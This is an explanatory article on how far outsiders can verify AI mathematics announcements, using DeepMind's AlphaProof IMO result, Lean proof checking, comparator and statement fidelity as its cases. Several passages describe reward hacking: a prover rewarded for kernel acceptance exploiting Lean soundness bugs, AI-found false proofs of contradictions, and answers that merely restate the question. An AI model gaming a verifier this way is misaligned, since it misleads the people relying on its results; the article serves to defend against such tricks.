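# AI mathematics announcements without published methods: what can be verified, with AlphaProof as the main case

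## What did DeepMind announce in July 2024, and what does such an announcement claim?

On 25 July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that its AI systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had together solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the oldest and best-known mathematics contest for school students. The solutions scored 28 of a possible 42 points, which would have earned a human contestant a silver medal. The announcement, a blog post titled *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), described how AlphaProof worked in a few paragraphs and a diagram. DeepMind published the methodology in *Nature* almost sixteen months later, on 12 November 2025.

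Until then the public had only an outline announcement, which claims a result and describes the system in general terms, without code, weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training), training data or full methods. AI laboratories often announce mathematical results this way. The practice is odd in mathematics, because a proof is right or wrong whoever wrote it, and a reader can sometimes verify everything a system produced while knowing almost nothing about the system. It is less clear how much of the announcement this verifies. AlphaProof is a convenient case for finding out, since anybody can now compare the guesses made in July 2024 with the later disclosures.

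### The contest and the score

Countries have sent their strongest school-age mathematicians to the IMO since 1959. The 2024 contest, held at the University of Bath in England, had 609 students from 108 countries, according to The New York Times' *Move Over, Mathematicians, Here Comes AlphaProof* (2024). Each contestant faces six problems from algebra, combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging), geometry and number theory, in two sessions of four and a half hours. Markers award up to seven points per problem, for a maximum of 42, and give little credit for an answer without a proof. Medals depend on total score. In 2024, students won 58 gold medals, for 29 points or more, 123 silver and 145 bronze. The mathematician Timothy Gowers noted in Scientific American's *AI Reaches Silver-Medal Level at This Year’s Math Olympiad* (2024) that only around 60 students scored higher than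 DeepMind's 28 points.

Two different programs earned those 28 points. AlphaProof earned 21 by solving two algebra problems and one number theory problem. One of the three was the hardest problem of the contest, which only five contestants had solved. AlphaGeometry 2, which works only on geometry, earned the other seven points on the geometry problem. It combines a language model with a symbolic engine, a program that derives geometric facts by fixed rules. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. The two systems therefore reached the silver-medal standard together.

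### Informal and formal proofs

Problem 1 of 2024 asks for all real numbers α such that, for every positive integer n, the sum ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n. The brackets mean "round down to a whole number". The answer is the even integers, and the proof that they work is short. If α = 2k for some integer k, nothing needs rounding, and the sum is 2k(1 + 2 + … + n) = kn(n + 1), which is a multiple of n. Proving that no other α works takes more effort.

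The short half is an informal proof. It uses ordinary language and symbols and leaves the reader to supply some of the steps (here, the formula for 1 + 2 + … + n). Mathematicians write nearly all their proofs this way, and how much they leave out depends on the intended reader. Chen (2024), for instance, warns that the solutions in *IMO 2024 Solution Notes* are terser than the official ones and use standard theorems that a beginner may not know. Competent readers judge whether an informal proof is convincing, and they sometimes miss a gap.

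A formal proof leaves no gaps of this kind. Its author writes every step in a formal language, with a fixed grammar and fixed rules of inference, so that a machine can check it. A program in which people write and check such proofs is a proof assistant, and AlphaProof uses one called Lean. Here is a complete statement and proof in Lean, from the examples in its manual:

```lean
example : 2 + 2 ≠ 5 := by decide
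```

It can be read aloud as "As an example, two plus two is not equal to five; the proof is by the procedure called *decide*." The formal statement is between the colon and `:=`, and the proof comes after `:=`. Here `decide` is a tactic, a small program that builds a proof, in this case by calculation. If a user tries the same tactic on the statement that 1 is not equal to 1, it fails with a message that the proposition is false. A user who has no proof yet can write `sorry` in its place, and Lean then records the statement as unproved. This is a natural way to set a problem for a machine, which can then try to replace `sorry` with a proof.

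Nobody has to trust the tactics. Each tactic produces a full proof in the system's basic logic, as Lean's manual explains, and this proof is then checked by the kernel, a small core program which only checks proofs. A faulty tactic may fail to find a proof, but it does not make the kernel accept a bad one. The kernel checks a neural network's proof in the same way, regardless of how the network found it or how strange it looks.

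Most statements of interest are longer than the example. Stating Problem 1 in Lean requires the real numbers, rounding, finite sums and divisibility, which would be tedious to build from scratch every time. Mathlib, the large community library for Lean, supplies them. Rothgang's *Introduction to Mathlib* lists 285,000 theorems, 135,000 definitions and 770 contributors. In the announcement, DeepMind thanked the contributors to Lean and Mathlib and wrote that AlphaProof would not have been possible without them.

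Problem 1 also shows that writing a formal statement involves decisions, because the problem asks for an answer that a theorem has to contain. Wieser (2024), writing for the AlphaProof team in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, an archived discussion among Lean users on the day of the announcement, confirmed the mathematician Floris van Doorn's guess about how the team handled this. The formal statement equated the set of all suitable α with a blank, and the system had to fill in the blank and prove the result.

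Aarhus University describes two lines of work in AI for research mathematics, formal and informal. Formal systems write proofs in Lean or a similar language, and a computer checks each step. Informal systems write ordinary mathematical prose, which human experts must check. AlphaProof is a formal system, as is AlphaProof Nexus, which DeepMind presented in May 2026.

### Training on proofs that pass the check

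DeepMind described AlphaProof as a pre-trained language model coupled with AlphaZero, the algorithm the company had earlier used to master chess, shogi and Go. AlphaZero uses reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training adjusts it towards those that earn a reward. In a board game, the reward comes from winning. Mathematics has no such obvious reward, since a program may reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and rewarding the answer would encourage that reasoning too. Lean removes this difficulty because its kernel's acceptance of a proof can serve as the reward. *Google DeepMind AI system reaches milestone in global math contest* (Quach, 2024) reports that Alex Davies, a research engineer at DeepMind, compared AlphaProof with the company's Go program AlphaGo: where AlphaGo searched over possible moves, AlphaProof looks for the right sequence of proof steps, and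 it can make fewer moves in any one attempt than a chess or Go system.

A chess program can make its own practice material by playing against itself. A theorem prover needs statements to prove, and it needs a great many of them of very different kinds, a point that *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) treats as the bottleneck which AlphaProof's designers had to break. People have written millions of mathematical problems in ordinary language and comparatively few in Lean. DeepMind's remedy was autoformalization, the machine translation of ordinary mathematical text into formal statements or proofs. At a press briefing, which Axios' *Google DeepMind AI becoming a math whiz* (2024) reported, the research engineer Thomas Hubert said that the team had first fine-tuned Gemini, Google's general language model, to translate a million problem statements from English into Lean. (To fine-tune a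 model is to train it further on one particular task.)

The diagram in the blog post shows the rest of the loop. A "formalizer network" turns informal problems into formal ones, and a "solver network" searches for a proof or a disproof of each. Training on the results that pass the check improves the solver, which then goes on to harder problems. Allowing disproofs helps because a mistranslated problem is often false, and disproving a false statement is just as useful for training as proving a true one.

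DeepMind wrote that this training covered millions of problems over a period of weeks before the contest. The company also ran the loop during the contest, on variations of the contest problems that the system generated, until it found a full solution. Further training on variations of a single problem while the system is trying to solve it is called test-time reinforcement learning. People translated the contest problems into formal language by hand, without using the translator.

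### What DeepMind made public and what it kept back

DeepMind's blog post of 25 July 2024 described the method in four or five paragraphs and included a diagram of the training loop and the score for each problem. It linked to a website with AlphaProof's Lean proofs of three problems, to which Lean experts had added comments to make them easier to follow. For the geometry problem, the post included a drawing and described the auxiliary point that AlphaGeometry 2 had introduced. DeepMind named the two mathematicians who had marked the solutions by the IMO's rules: Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, and Joseph Myers, who had chaired the committee that selected the 2024 problems. It also named several dozen team members, some of whom answered questions from reporters and Lean users.

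DeepMind did not release AlphaProof's code or weights, and nobody outside the company could read the million training problems or their translations. It published no paper with the post and did not disclose how much computing power it had used. Well-informed people raised these gaps in the Lean discussion. Kevin Lacker asked what counted as a single step in AlphaProof's search, and Wieser replied that this probably belonged to the technical details DeepMind had promised to release soon. Van Doorn asked how much computing power had gone into the result. Jason Rute, who knew the earlier research on machine theorem proving well, could not tell what the system had been doing for three days.

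Outline announcements differ a good deal in how much they offer a sceptical reader. In the same post, DeepMind disclosed much less about a third system than about AlphaProof. This system was built on Gemini, reasoned in ordinary language and needed no translation into Lean. DeepMind said that it had tried the system on the same six problems and that "the results showed great promise", but the post gave neither a score nor a solution from it.

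### Six claims in one announcement

The phrase "silver-medal standard" combines several claims, and a reader may accept some and doubt others. The Lean users did so within minutes. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist, asked, with a smile, whether one could claim a silver medal after spending three days on one of the problems. Heather Macbeth asked whether the system had found the answers itself or had been given them with the questions. Both were congratulating the team, and neither was suggesting that the proofs were wrong. Such an announcement can be divided into six claims, any of which can be false even if those before it are true.

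1. The proof is valid. For AlphaProof this means that the three Lean files contain complete proofs of the formal statements in them. The files themselves are the evidence, since anyone who installs Lean can run them through the kernel again and list the axioms on which they rest.

2. The formal statement matches the problem. This is the matter of statement fidelity, and the kernel is no help with it: according to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean can establish that somebody has proved a statement, but not that the statement is the intended one. Even a harmless phrase leaves the translator a choice. Google's *The formal-imo benchmark*, a later collection of IMO problems in Lean, discusses two ways to write "there are 12 users, each with a score": one can posit an unspecified collection with twelve members, or let the numbers from 0 to 11 stand for the users. Those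 two are equivalent, but a small slip in a choice of this sort can produce a different problem. The evidence here is a comparison of the formal statement with the official text by people who read both languages well.

3. The system did the work. DeepMind claimed that AlphaProof determined the answers and proved them, while people translated the problems beforehand. Google DeepMind (2025) later added that experts had also translated the proofs back out of the formal language. A valid proof of the right statement could still owe its main idea to a person, and nothing in the kernel's verdict would reveal it. What bears on this claim is provenance, the record of how a result came about, including logs of the run and a list of everything that people supplied before, during and after it.

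4. It did so under the stated conditions. A contest score means something because every contestant works under the same rules, and DeepMind's systems worked under others: the company stated that they had solved one problem within minutes and had taken up to three days over the rest. Records of time and hardware bear on this claim, together with the marking scheme and the reports of the people who applied it.

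5. The system has general ability of that kind. Hardly anyone cares about four particular problems for their own sake. Readers take them as a sample, and DeepMind encouraged this when it wrote that AlphaGeometry 2 could solve 83 per cent of the IMO geometry problems of the previous 25 years; it gave no such percentage for AlphaProof. How far the ability extends was in dispute from the first day. Buzzard answered "No" when another user asked whether AlphaProof could already be tried on research mathematics, while Gowers told *The New York Times* that a useful research tool could not be all that far away. The evidence that would count is a set of results on many new problems, chosen by somebody other than the developer, with the failures reported beside the successes.

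6. The system works by the stated method. DeepMind attributed the result to reinforcement learning in the manner of AlphaZero, on a large library of machine-translated problems. Rute wondered whether "AlphaZero" might be mere branding for something quite different. Others looked for clues in the proofs, whose syntax was so peculiar that Kim Morrison, another Lean user, took it as a sign of a system that had learned by playing against Lean more than by reading human proofs. Gowers, for all his admiration, said at the press briefing that it would take further research to analyse how the AI had done it. A full description of the method bears on this claim, and so do experiments that remove one component at a time to see what is lost; the best evidence would be a second group that builds the system from the description and gets similar results.

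## What can anyone check once the formal proofs are published?

Of the six claims in DeepMind's announcement, the easiest for an outsider to verify is that the proofs are valid. Anyone with a computer and some patience can check AlphaProof's three Lean proofs without access to the system that found them. The checking takes some care because in 2025 and 2026 several people got Lean to accept bogus proofs. Most of the checks below are meant to catch such tricks or accidents.

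### Why the author does not matter

Checking a formal proof is like checking a factorization, but on a much larger scale. For example, 1,000,001 is not a prime number, because it equals 101 × 9,901. Finding those factors takes a search, but anyone can check them with one multiplication, wherever they came from.

In Lean's logic, every expression has a type. The number 2 has the type "natural number". A statement is a type, and its members are its proofs, so a proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. To check a proof, the kernel computes its type and compares that type with the statement. It also checks that every function in the proof is applied to an argument of the right type. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing such checkers, describes the kernel as the minimum machinery needed to build and check expressions in Lean's logic. The kernel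 receives no information about the proof's author or the tactics and search used to find it, so these cannot affect the result.

The verdict assumes that Lean's logic and the three standard axioms that most of Mathlib uses are consistent. One axiom makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Another lets a mathematician treat related objects as a single object, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction. The third, the axiom of choice, allows picking a member from any non-empty collection. Few mathematicians object to any of these. The verdict also assumes that the kernel implements the logic correctly and that the compiler and hardware work. Everything that has to be trusted is called the trusted base, and the kernel is kept small to limit it.

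A proof's origin doesn't affect whether it is valid, but it does affect how likely the checks are to have missed something, and therefore how much checking the proof needs. The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proofs, whose authors may make mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the user. It classes AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious. This need not imply wrongdoing by the developer, because a system rewarded whenever Lean accepts a proof gets the same reward for exploiting a bug in Lean as for finding a valid proof.

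### Fixing the version

Problem 2 of the 2024 contest, for example, is to find all pairs (a, b) of positive integers for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is the same for all large enough n. The only such pair is (1, 1), for which both expressions always equal 2. AlphaProof's file contains a formal version of this claim and a proof of it.

The file contains a list of tactic calls, which Lean must run to build the expression that the kernel checks. Tactics and the names of Mathlib theorems change between releases, so a proof that worked one year may fail the next. Anyone checking an old proof must therefore find out which versions of Lean and Mathlib it was written for and install them.

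In November 2025, three days after the *Nature* article appeared, Timothy Chow copied a proof from the last page of its supplement and got an error at a tactic called `field_simp`. He asked whether he had done something wrong or Lean had changed. Alex Meiburg replied that the tactic was now substantially different and suggested a substitute. Wieser (2025), who had started the thread, *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, pointed Chow to the earliest commit (saved revision) of DeepMind's formal-imo repository, which specifies the Lean version that the paper used. He added that the paper also links to the exact version of PutnamBench, a collection of problems in Lean from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for North American undergraduates.

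An error of this kind means that a newer version of Lean could not rebuild the proof from the old instructions. The old version presumably still can, so the error is not evidence against the proof. But readers need to know which version was used, and an announcement can easily leave that out. Without it, Chow would have had to repair the proof, and a sceptic could fairly have asked whose proof it was afterwards.

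Chow had to copy the Putnam proofs from a PDF because DeepMind had deliberately not released them as plain text. Wieser explained that George Tsoukalas, one of PutnamBench's creators, had worried about leakage. Plain text on the web easily ends up in the training data of later models, and a benchmark is of little use once the models have seen its solutions. The PDF makes this less likely, but it means extra work for anyone who wants to run the proofs. The IMO proofs did not raise this conflict because, according to Wieser, the code in the paper is effectively what DeepMind had released in 2024, with the comments removed.

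### Building, and looking for gaps

With the right versions installed, the reader runs `lake build` to build the project and looks for errors. The Lean community's checklist *Did you prove it?* requires a properly laid out project, not a standalone file. It also includes checking that the build compiles the file containing the main theorem, since a project can build without errors without compiling that file. DeepMind published the 2024 proofs as annotated web pages, so anyone who wants to check Problem 2 must first copy the text into a project.

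If a theorem builds successfully, its proof has no unfinished steps, failed tactics or `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof. An editor shows this as two blue check marks beside the theorem. But if the proof cites a lemma from another file and that lemma's proof is `sorry`, the theorem still gets its check marks.

The next step is therefore to list the axioms. The command `#print axioms`, followed by the theorem's name, prints every axiom that the theorem and everything it cites depend on. For the proof of Problem 2, the list should contain only the three standard axioms. If `sorryAx` appears, the proof or something it cites has a gap. Any other axiom is an extra assumption, and the proof holds only if that assumption does. Rute (2025) wrote that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

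The list also shows whether the proof relied on native evaluation. Long calculations are slow in the kernel, so Lean can run them as compiled code and accept the answer as an axiom. This adds Lean's compiler, and much else, to the trusted base. Irving (2025) derived a contradiction in a test version of Lean because the kernel calculated a certain constant as 18,446,744,073,709,551,615, while compiled code calculated it as 1. Any statement can be proved from a contradiction. Henrik Böving had a fix ready within five hours.

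A year later, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) gave a more dramatic example, a screenshot of a very short proof of that theorem with blue check marks beside it. The security company's researchers had found a flaw in Lean's function for extracting parts of text strings, present in all stable versions up to 4.33.1. The kernel was not at fault. A trick that depends on what compiled code does has to bring in the result as an axiom, which readers can see by printing the proof's axioms but not from the check marks alone.

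### Replaying the proof and comparing the theorem

The checks so far all run inside the Lean session that ran the tactics. Tactics are programs, so a malicious one could tamper with the session, for example by adding a theorem to Lean's records without sending it through the kernel. A tool called lean4checker guards against this by reading the compiled files from disk and running their contents through the kernel again in a fresh process. This would also catch an accidental bug in how Lean keeps its records. However, lean4checker assumes that the files are correctly formatted, so an attacker who can write malformed files may still get past it.

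The strictest check in the manual uses a program called comparator, which the Lean developers wrote for a series of AI mathematics competitions. It needs two files. The reader writes the challenge file, which states the theorem and puts `sorry` where the proof should be, and the other party supplies the solution file. For Problem 2 a challenge could look like this:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem imo_2024_p2 :
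    {(a, b) : ℕ × ℕ | 0 < a ∧ 0 < b ∧ ∃ g N, 0 < g ∧ 0 < N ∧
      ∀ n ≥ N, Nat.gcd (a ^ n + b) (b ^ n + a) = g} = {(1, 1)} := by
  sorry
```

According to its documentation, Comparator builds both files in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the system where a hostile program can do little harm, and exports the results to a plain format. Outside the sandbox, it checks that the two theorems are the same, down to every definition they use. This prevents a submission from passing by changing what a symbol means, which a reader skimming the file might miss. Comparator then checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and finally runs everything through the kernel. On request, it also runs one or more independent kernels.

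Comparator requires an exact match, which is awkward for readers who want to write their own Lean statement of the problem. Two people who translate Problem 2 into Lean will rarely write the same thing, and comparator will reject AlphaProof's theorem if it differs from the challenge in some harmless detail. The reader can fix this by proving in the solution file that AlphaProof's version implies their own, which takes a few lines for small differences. No checker can decide whether either version correctly states the IMO problem.

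When a problem asks for an answer as well as a proof, and the formal challenge leaves the answer blank, a solution can fill the blank by restating the question. If the problem asks which pairs have a property, the submitted answer can be "the pairs that have the property", which has a trivial proof that every kernel accepts. Comparator's documentation gives the example of a challenge to settle the Riemann hypothesis in which the submitted answer is the Riemann hypothesis itself. It advises users always to have a further verifier, possibly a person, check whatever fills a blank. This check is easy for Problem 2 because {(1, 1)} is plainly an answer rather than a restatement of the question.

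Following all these steps in this order would be a mistake with a file from a stranger, because building a Lean file runs any programs it contains. Comparator requires that the user has not compiled the submission beforehand, since a hostile file could alter the challenge when compiled. The simple order is reasonable for AlphaProof's proofs, which come from a known company and which many people have read. A suspicious reader should start with comparator on a clean machine.

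In July 2024 nobody applied this standard to AlphaProof. As late as December 2025, Rute thought comparator was in beta at best and did not know whether anyone used it. Comparator also needs companion tools that match the project's Lean version, which may make it awkward to use on a proof from 2024. SafeVerify, an older tool with a similar purpose, has a version for Lean 4.9.0, which came out shortly before the contest.

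### When the kernel itself is wrong

All of this assumes that the kernel is correct, and in the summer of 2026 it turned out several times that it was not. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which he had produced with the help of AI. The conjecture says that repeatedly halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding one, eventually takes every positive integer to 1. The file contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it. So did nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey had written in another programming language.

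*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026), by Lean's chief architect, de Moura, explains what happened. Lean users define many types by listing the ways to build their members. When one such type occurred inside another and had a parameter that its members never used, the kernel dropped the parameter without checking it, so an ill-formed expression there could go undetected. Nanoda checked that parameter but had an unrelated bug, and the proof contained an expression that exploited both bugs. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction on 28 July, and the developers pushed a fix an hour after his report. The nanoda bug had been fixed a week earlier, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the nanoda bug report.

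According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the notes for the release that fixed the bug, it could be exploited even through comparator. Patrick Hulin had found a different bug days earlier with GPT-5.6 Sol, but according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), that one could be exploited only by a hostile program running in the same process as the kernel, which comparator avoids.

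Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used the company's internal models to find three more ways to prove a contradiction, which the developers fixed in August. One involved how the kernel decides whether two expressions are equal by definition. Its conservative test may confirm A = B and B = C but not A = C. To save time, the kernel stored its positive results and inferred A = C from them. The result for A and C could then depend on earlier comparisons, and a carefully built input turned this into a contradiction. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) reports that nanoda caught both exploits of this bug. Nanoda accepted the false proof based on another bug, an incomplete test for whether an expression is a statement. A third kernel, lean4lean, is believed to be immune to that one. The last bug was a memory error that needed a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, and it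 did not affect kernels built without Lean's own runtime software.

A second kernel therefore helps considerably, but it helps most if it was written independently. Lean4lean shared the bug behind the Collatz disproof because that part of its code was ported from the official kernel. Its advantage is instead that, as *Lean4Lean* (2024) explains, a kernel written in Lean can itself be formally verified. By late 2026 the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test bench, was comparing about three dozen checkers, counting variants, on a collection of valid and invalid proofs. The current official kernel rejected all 97 invalid proofs. It took about 34 minutes of computing time to recheck all of Mathlib, compared with about one minute for the fastest checker.

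Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* that researchers have found such bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants too, and that another may turn up tomorrow. This should worry someone checking Problem 2 very little, because Selsam's three exploits all need a deliberately constructed input, according to the notes to version 4.34.0, and AlphaProof's printed proofs consist of ordinary tactic calls. A reader who installs an old version to run an old proof also gets the old kernel with its bugs. Those who want the repaired kernel have to adapt the proof to a current version, as Meiburg suggested to Chow.

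### Induction on the number 12

Floris van Doorn read the first lines of AlphaProof's files within about an hour of their release and called them "so incredibly ugly, it's amazing". The proof of Problem 2 opens with an induction on the number 12, written as `(10)+2`.

Induction is the standard way to prove something about all natural numbers: one proves it for 0 (the base case), then proves that if it holds for k it also holds for k + 1 (the induction step). But Problem 2 has nothing to do with the number 12. The statement to prove is the same whatever k is, so the base case is the entire problem, and the induction step asks for a proof that the statement implies itself. AlphaProof solved the whole problem inside the base case. It then finished the induction step with `congr 26`, a tactic for showing that two expressions agree part by part, here to a depth of 26, where a person would have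 told Lean to use the assumption. The same manoeuvre works on a trivial statement:

```lean
example : 2 + 2 ≠ 5 := by
  induction (10) + 2
  · decide
  · assumption
```

The third line proves that 2 + 2 is not 5. The other lines contribute nothing to the proof, but they are correct. The rule of induction on k applies to any statement, including one that does not mention k, and all the types pass the kernel's check.

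Van Doorn found other curiosities, such as `(u<|@@↑(( (-a ))))` where a person would write `u (-a)`. Kevin Lacker compared this to AlphaGo, which made pointless moves in winning positions because a win by one point counted as much as a win by twenty. He said a proof with a few pointless steps is just as valid, and thought a human contestant would deserve full marks for it. Van Doorn also expected the markers to be forgiving. The comparison fits what DeepMind had disclosed about the training, which rewarded proofs that Lean accepted, though nobody outside the company knew then whether length also counted.

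Not all of AlphaProof's proofs look like this. The supplement to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, by Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, includes a proof only a few lines long of a problem from the 2020 contest. The problem gives four positive numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d with sum 1 and asks for a proof that (a + 2b + 3c + 4d)·aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ is less than 1. AlphaProof applied the weighted inequality between geometric and arithmetic means, which gives aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ ≤ a² + b² + c² + d². It left the remaining polynomial inequality to a tactic designed for such inequalities, with hints such as the cube of a − b. A mathematician could follow this idea at once and might well have thought of it.

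The kernel accepts both proofs, but they differ in what a person can learn from them. Lean does not check the comments that Lean experts added to the 2024 proofs, so a reader who relies on them to follow the argument is trusting the experts who wrote them. Kim Morrison thought that even a proof nobody can understand would be useful in research, because mathematicians often want to know whether a minor lemma is true before they build on it.

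### Checking a proof in ordinary language

None of this machinery works on a proof written in prose. In *Mathematical Proof Between Generations*, Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues describe a striking difference between how mathematicians define a proof in theory, as a chain of formal steps, and how they use proofs in practice, where a reader has to judge the steps the author left out. That judgement depends on who the reader is, how much time they have and how far they trust the author.

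The author's identity matters when a proof is written in natural language. An expert will read quickly over a routine step in a careful colleague's paper, usually with good reason, but a language model writes just as fluently when the step is wrong. DeepMind gave this as a reason for using Lean, warning in its announcement that approaches based on natural language can "hallucinate plausible but incorrect intermediate reasoning steps" (Google DeepMind, 2024). With a formal proof, the expert only has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, which for Problem 2 take up a few lines.

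Checking a proof this way requires somebody to write it formally. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations that draws on more than 600 replies from the mathematical community, asks AI laboratories to formalize their proofs as far as possible and to supply a challenge file for comparator with each. Where this would take too long, they should state clearly how much of the proof is formal. A proof that is formal except for some well-known theorems is a reasonable compromise, since the reader then knows exactly which theorems to look up.

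### What a valid proof leaves open

The kernel would accept the proof of Problem 2 whether a person had written it, AlphaProof had found it in a second or a month, or the system had failed on a thousand similar problems. Its acceptance is therefore no evidence about how long the search took, how much people helped, how often the system fails or what method it used. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that people call reproducing a result: rebuilding the formal proof, rerunning the process that found it, and reconstructing the mathematical argument independently. Outsiders have been able to rebuild AlphaProof's IMO proofs since July 2024, and a patient mathematician can work out the argument behind them, but only DeepMind could rerun the search.

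One figure in the *Nature* article marks Problem 2 of 2024 as unsolved, while another prints AlphaProof's complete proof of it. Thomas Moulin asked Lean users about this discrepancy in February 2026. The two figures may well refer to different runs with different amounts of computing. Anyone can check that the proof is valid by running the file, but this doesn't show which AlphaProof run produced it.

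## Does the formal statement say what the original problem says?

Lean's kernel can verify that AlphaProof proved three formal statements, but the medal claim is about three exam problems written in ordinary English. A formal statement is faithful if it means the same as the original problem, so that a proof of one settles the other. No program can certify this, because only the formal statement is in a language with fixed rules. A translation can compile, and even have a proof, after its meaning has changed. Jiang and colleagues therefore separate kernel verification from semantic review, in which a person checks whether the translation has kept the intended mathematics.

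### How a small slip changes a theorem

A small translation mistake can change a problem's answer, as one of AlphaProof's own IMO problems shows. Problem 1 is to find all real numbers α for which ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n for every positive integer n. Mathlib has two functions for rounding down. One returns an integer, and the other returns a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) and gives 0 for every negative input. If a translator used the natural-number version by mistake, every term would be 0 for any negative α, and the sum would be 0, which is a multiple of every n. Every negative number would then be a solution to the formal problem, so the correct answer to the IMO problem, the even integers, would be wrong for the formal version.

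Problem 2 is about pairs of positive integers. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so the translator has to add the conditions a > 0 and b > 0. Without these conditions, a could be 0, and the two expressions aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a would become b and bⁿ, whose greatest common divisor is always b. Every pair (0, b) with b > 0 would then be a solution, in addition to (1, 1).

These two errors make the expected theorem false, while others make it easier to prove. Problem 1 asks for all solutions. If the translator writes only that the even integers are among them, the proof takes one line of algebra, because it no longer has to show that there are no other solutions.

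A statement can also become trivial when it is formalized. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) gives an example from FormalMath, a large collection of problems in Lean. In the original problem, the terms a_d of a sequence, taken over all divisors d of n, add up to 2ⁿ for every positive integer n, and the task is to prove that n divides a_n. The Lean version leaves out the word "positive". Mathlib gives 0 an empty set of divisors, so for n = 0 the assumption becomes 0 = 1. Anything follows from a false assumption, so the theorem is vacuous, and the kernel correctly accepts a proof that takes a line or two and uses no number theory.

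Many slips come from a Lean convention that surprises newcomers: a function returns a value for every input of the right type, even where mathematicians would leave it undefined. Thus 2/0 is 0, the real square root of −1 is 0, and in the natural numbers 2 − 3 is 0. Another FormalMath problem compares the set M of numbers a² + 1 with the set N of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive integers. M is {2, 5, 10, 17, …}. The members of N depend on where the subtraction takes place:

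| b | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b² − 4b + 5 in the integers | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| b² − 4b + 5 in Lean's natural numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 17 |

In the integers, N contains everything in M and also the number 1, so M is a proper subset of N. The Lean version makes the same claim about the natural numbers, where N no longer contains 1 or 2 and is a proper subset of M. The Lean statement is therefore false, and no prover can prove it.

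### Problems that ask for an answer

All three problems that AlphaProof solved ask for an answer as well as a proof. The translator can write the correct answer into the formal statement, so that the system only has to prove it, or leave the answer blank, so that the system has to find it too. How much harder the second version is depends on the problem. In Problem 2, most people would guess the answer, because the pair (1, 1) is the only one that obviously works. Problem 6 concerns functions f on the rational numbers such that, for all x and y, either f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y or f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y). It asks for the smallest c such that f(r) + f(−r) never takes more than c different values, and little in the question suggests that c is 2.

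On the day of the announcement, Kevin Buzzard told other Lean users in the discussion Wieser had opened that DeepMind had done the hard version. He wrote that he would otherwise have been "ripping the claim to shreds".

According to comparator's documentation, a system can fill a blank by restating the question. A ban on exact copies would not prevent this. For Problem 1, the system could offer "the set of all α for which the sum is a multiple of n for every n greater than 1", which is the same set as in the question because every integer is a multiple of 1. Mathematicians can tell an answer from a restatement, but they have no formal definition of an answer that a checker could apply.

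DeepMind used what Wieser called "some elaborator tricks" to prevent the system from filling the blank with something that would change the type of the equation. (The elaborator is the part of Lean that works out what abbreviated input means.) Changing the type could change the question, because Lean may interpret one side of an equation in light of the other. For example, 1/2 = 0 is true in the natural numbers and false in the real numbers. The tricks don't block an answer that only restates the question, since it has the right type. Readers have to rule that out themselves, which is easy for all three of AlphaProof's answers.

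Hubert and colleagues later explained that these answers came from Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could also run Python code. They asked it for 500 candidate answers to each problem that needed one. The correct answer was among them every time, even for Problem 5, which AlphaProof never solved. AlphaProof then searched for up to ten minutes for a disproof of each candidate. It eliminated 99 per cent of the wrong answers to Problem 1 and 98 per cent of those to Problem 2, but only 7 per cent of those to Problem 6.

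The form of the problems probably explains the difference. A wrong answer to Problem 1 can usually be refuted with a single counterexample. "All integers", for instance, fails at α = 1, because 1 + 2 is not a multiple of 2. But refuting the answer 5 to Problem 6 requires proving that some smaller bound holds for every function of this kind, which is already a good part of solving the problem.

Gemini proposed answers to the problems, and AlphaProof sorted through them and proved the correct ones. In 2024 Google DeepMind had credited AlphaProof with both steps, writing that it solved the problems "by determining the answer and proving it was correct". No person supplied the answers, so the two systems together still solved the harder version of the problems, which requires finding the answer as well as proving it.

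The published proofs cannot confirm any of this. The theorem for Problem 6 contains the number 2 whether a person or a machine put it there, and some early readers concluded from it that DeepMind had supplied the answer. In Wieser's thread on the *Nature* article, Oliver Tacmon similarly observed that the formal proof for Problem 2 does not show how anyone came to guess (1, 1). The evidence for the hard version is testimony, mainly from the team and from Gowers, who within two days of the announcement described the guessing and elimination of candidates.

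### Translating the contest problems by hand

Experts at DeepMind translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean as soon as the organizers released them. According to Hubert and colleagues, the team had consulted the two judges, Gowers and Myers, who cared mainly about whether the system could solve the formally stated problems. Hubert and colleagues also compare the translation into Lean with the IMO's practice of giving contestants the problems in their own language.

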